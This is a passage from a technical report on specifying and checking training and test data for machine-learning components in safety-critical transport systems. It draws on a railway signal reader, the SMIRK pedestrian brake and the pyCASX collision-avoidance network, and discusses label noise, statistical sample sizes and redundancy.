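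Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training program averages the adjustments from a batch of examples before it changes the model. The adjustments from random wrong labels roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels reinforce each other. Larger batches made their networks more robust, as this explanation predicts. Making some wrong labels more common than others made little difference until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

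Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a similar result for certain classifiers as the amount of training data grows without limit. If there are *K* classes and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the incorrect classes, such a classifier can still approach the best possible accuracy if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For three signal colours, the threshold is two-thirds. At that point each colour receives a third of the labels, whatever the signal shows, so the labels contain no information about the signal.

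Real projects have limited data, especially for rare hazards. If a training set has 100,000 images, ten of which show an obstacle, and 1 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, about 1,000 images will be falsely labelled "obstacle". With so many false labels, ten correct examples may be too few for the model to learn from.

Annotators' mistakes are also rarely random. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes badly drawn boxes to fatigue and links them more to the individual annotator than to the image. Its remedy is to estimate an average error and shift the boxes by that amount. This can correct only the part of the error that has a consistent direction.

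Other recent evidence is indirect. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) corrupted some of the training videos in Cholec80, a set of recorded operations, and measured how well a program could then find annotation errors in other videos. The score is the chance, in per cent, that the program ranks a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one. With wrong labels in 20 per cent of the training videos, the score fell from 92.0 to 90.4. When the researchers instead put the stages of the operation in the wrong order, it fell from 78.5 to 75.4. This shows that one method for finding errors tolerates some bad training data, but it is little evidence of how well a model that has to recognise the stages itself would tolerate them. Saeeda writes that the effect of annotation errors on the performance of driving systems is still not well enough understood.

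A DQR for training labels, like the one for test labels, should therefore limit errors within each important condition. For a signal reader, it might allow up to 5 per cent of all labels to be wrong, but no more than 10 per cent in any of the 12 combinations of colour and lighting. Checking 30 random labels from one combination and finding no errors is enough to support the 10 per cent limit for that combination at 95 per cent confidence. Covering all 12 would take 360 checks, or about seven hours at the ImageNet experts' pace, and would catch the low-sun mistake.

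### The railway signal reader

Picard and colleagues divide the work of specifying data for their signal reader among three documents.

| Document | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Definition Standard | About 50 recommendations for any machine-learning system | Avoid near-copies of the same image in the validation and test sets |
| Dataset Requirement Specification | What the dataset for this system must contain | A stated range of light levels, because the system must work day and night |
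| Dataset Verification Plan | A way to check each requirement | A program that compares the height of the sun in the images with the specified distribution |

Three experts write them together. One knows the railway, one knows the cameras, and one knows machine learning.

The specification has to turn a phrase such as "day and night" into a measurable range, for example of light levels or of the sun's height. The experts also have to decide which other features matter. Train drivers know from experience that speed makes signals harder to recognise, but a model may also be sensitive to things that don't affect people, such as temperature. The experts therefore look for anything that could alter the image, including mechanical effects such as a banked track or a vibrating camera, which change the angle at which the signal appears.

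Picard and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult because a feature's effect depends on the model, which the developer may not have chosen yet. They suggest refining the specification alongside the model.

The sun check shows how the documents fit together. A program uses the time and the camera's GPS position to calculate how high the sun was when each image was taken. It then counts the images in each range of heights and compares the counts with the distribution in the specification. The dataset passes if the error in every range is at most 10 per cent. The experts have to write this check before anyone collects images, because the recording equipment must store the time and position.

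The 10 per cent tolerance could be relative or in percentage points. Suppose the sun should be below 5 degrees in 2 per cent of the images. If the tolerance is relative, the share must be between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent. If it is in percentage points, any share from 0 to 12 per cent passes. The relative version is safer but strict for small categories. A random sample of 10,000 images from service would fail in this category about one time in seven. Picard and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10 per cent or report any result from running the check.

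The size of the dataset is also measurable. The standard asks for enough images to estimate performance with suitable confidence, and suggests using bounds based on Bernstein's inequality. In its usual form, the number of independent images needed is

n = ln(2/δ) · (2σ² + 2ε/3) / ε²,

where *ε* is the margin of error, *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it, and *σ²* is the variance, which for a failure rate *r* is r(1 − r). For a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, this gives about 39,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, requires 1.84 million. A developer who has to estimate the variance from the same images needs somewhat more than 39,000.

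Other recommendations require judgement. The standard recommends that the recording equipment be "as close as possible" to the equipment in service, and allows unrepresentative proportions of the signal classes if the developer justifies them. The specification must also ensure that the model learns no additional behaviour from the dataset, or that any such behaviour is harmless, which nobody can check by counting images.

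### SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a demonstrator of a pedestrian emergency brake. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data.

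The developers, from Swedish companies and a research institute, used AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases. They wrote 20 data requirements under the four properties that AMLAS uses.

| Property | Example of a requirement | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images show a road from the car's viewpoint | Reviewed the programs that generated the images |
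| Completeness | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 m | Plotted the distances |
| Balance | The mix of ages and sexes ensures fairness | Compared the mix with Swedish accident figures |
| Accuracy | Boxes contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large in any dimension | Relied on the simulator's labels and inspected a sample |

Distances and box sizes are easy to measure, but fairness is a matter of judgement because the requirement sets no proportions. The team roughly followed the mix of people killed in Swedish traffic accidents but raised the share of women from 31 to 37.5 per cent. The requirement for "different levels of occlusion", meaning how much of a pedestrian is hidden, doesn't define the levels either.

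A table in the safety case links each data requirement to the safety or performance requirements it supports. For example, the 10 per cent limit on box size supports a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. The team took that limit from an earlier study of pedestrian detection rather than calculating it from the 50 cm requirement. If a walking person's outline is 1 m wide and the box extends 10 per cent too far on one side, the box's centre moves by 5 cm. For sideways position, the label tolerance is therefore much stricter than the function seems to need.

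The team simulated 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, and 20 for each of five shapes such as cones and cubes. It put each human figure in only one dataset to keep the datasets independent. The only child figure was in the final test data, so the training set contained no children. The collection as a whole met the completeness requirement to include all types of pedestrian, but the training set did not. The model still found 99.4 per cent of the children within 80 m, its required range, but only 76 per cent of those further away.

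In the final test, the pedestrian detector alone gave false alarms on 0.21 per cent of images within 80 m, twice the permitted rate. Adding the anomaly detector reduced this to 0.015 per cent but increased the share of pedestrians missed within 50 m from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. That was still below the limit of 7 per cent, which applies to single images, and the system processes at least ten images a second. SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23.

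The team could not work out what to require of images without pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects that someone adds, so its backgrounds vary far less than real ones. The team had to add some cylinders to the training images to teach the model to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. The team considers it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

### A collision-avoidance network

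ACAS X, which advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft, looks up its advice in tables that are hard to fit into certified avionics hardware. A neural network can reproduce the tables in much less space. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* defines the operational design domain (ODD) for pyCASX, a system that compresses its data in this way.

In this method, the developer first describes the users, their tasks and the situations in which the whole system will operate. The developer then divides the system into functions, identifies those that use machine learning, and sets the range and distribution of each of their inputs. For example, a limit on the aircraft's climb rate might become a range of vertical speeds that the training data has to cover.

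An auditor can compare the dataset with these ranges and distributions, and trace them to the original description. The description depends on judgements about, for example, which encounters between aircraft are plausible. For pyCASX, the method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same use had. More detail makes gaps in the data easier to find, but it isn't evidence that the network gives better advice.

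Label errors are a much smaller problem here because the correct outputs come from the tables. The developer can also combine the network with conventional software that guarantees the right output, an arrangement known as a Safety Net. If that software stores a correction for every table entry the network gets wrong, poor training data increases memory use but does not reduce safety.

SMIRK's labels also came from software, so neither case shows how a developer should set a limit on human labelling errors in training data. Picard and colleagues give no such limit, although their signal reader depends on human labels.

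### Does only test performance matter?

A developer could argue that requirements for training data are unnecessary, because the aircraft doesn't carry the training set and a model that works is equally safe whether its training labels were good or bad. Rolnick and colleagues trained useful networks on mostly wrong labels. On this view, the developer should spend the money on a better test instead.

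An authority would have little reason to insist on a particular label error rate in training when testing can demonstrate the required failure rate. For example, if a function may fail at most once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 independent test cases without a failure would demonstrate this at 95 per cent confidence.

The test data still needs accurate labels, full coverage, the right proportions and a known origin. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that expert-checked test sets remain necessary. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers put the same systematic errors into the training and validation labels. The models appeared to perform well even when 25 per cent of the labels were wrong.

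Errors in the test labels alone can also distort a model's measured performance. Budach and colleagues found that when 20 per cent of test labels were wrong, classifiers looked up to about 10 per cent worse than they were. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) added box errors of a realistic size to the validation labels of Argoverse 2, a driving dataset. One detector's score fell by more than the lead that had once made it the best on that dataset.

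Penquitt and colleagues estimate that KITTI's original labels omit 41.5 per cent of the visible objects, including those in areas KITTI deliberately ignores. They describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable after re-annotation, but Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six to first on KITTI. A developer choosing the top-scoring detector would therefore have chosen a different one on the original labels than on the new ones.

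Good test results also depend on records of the training data, which show whether the test images were new to the model.

Tests alone are not enough for the most dangerous functions. For large aircraft, aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate at 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours.

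Engineers usually reach such figures by combining several safeguards, because better training data alone is not enough. Picard and colleagues' signal reader, for example, has two redundant channels. If each channel used its own model and misread one signal in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same signal about once in a million signals.

If 1 per cent of each model's mistakes come from the same fault in the training labels, both models will fail on the same signal about 11 times in a million. A test on 3,000 signals would have only about a 3 per cent chance of showing even one such failure. The developer therefore needs evidence about the training data, such as records showing that different people labelled different images for each model, under separately written annotation rules.
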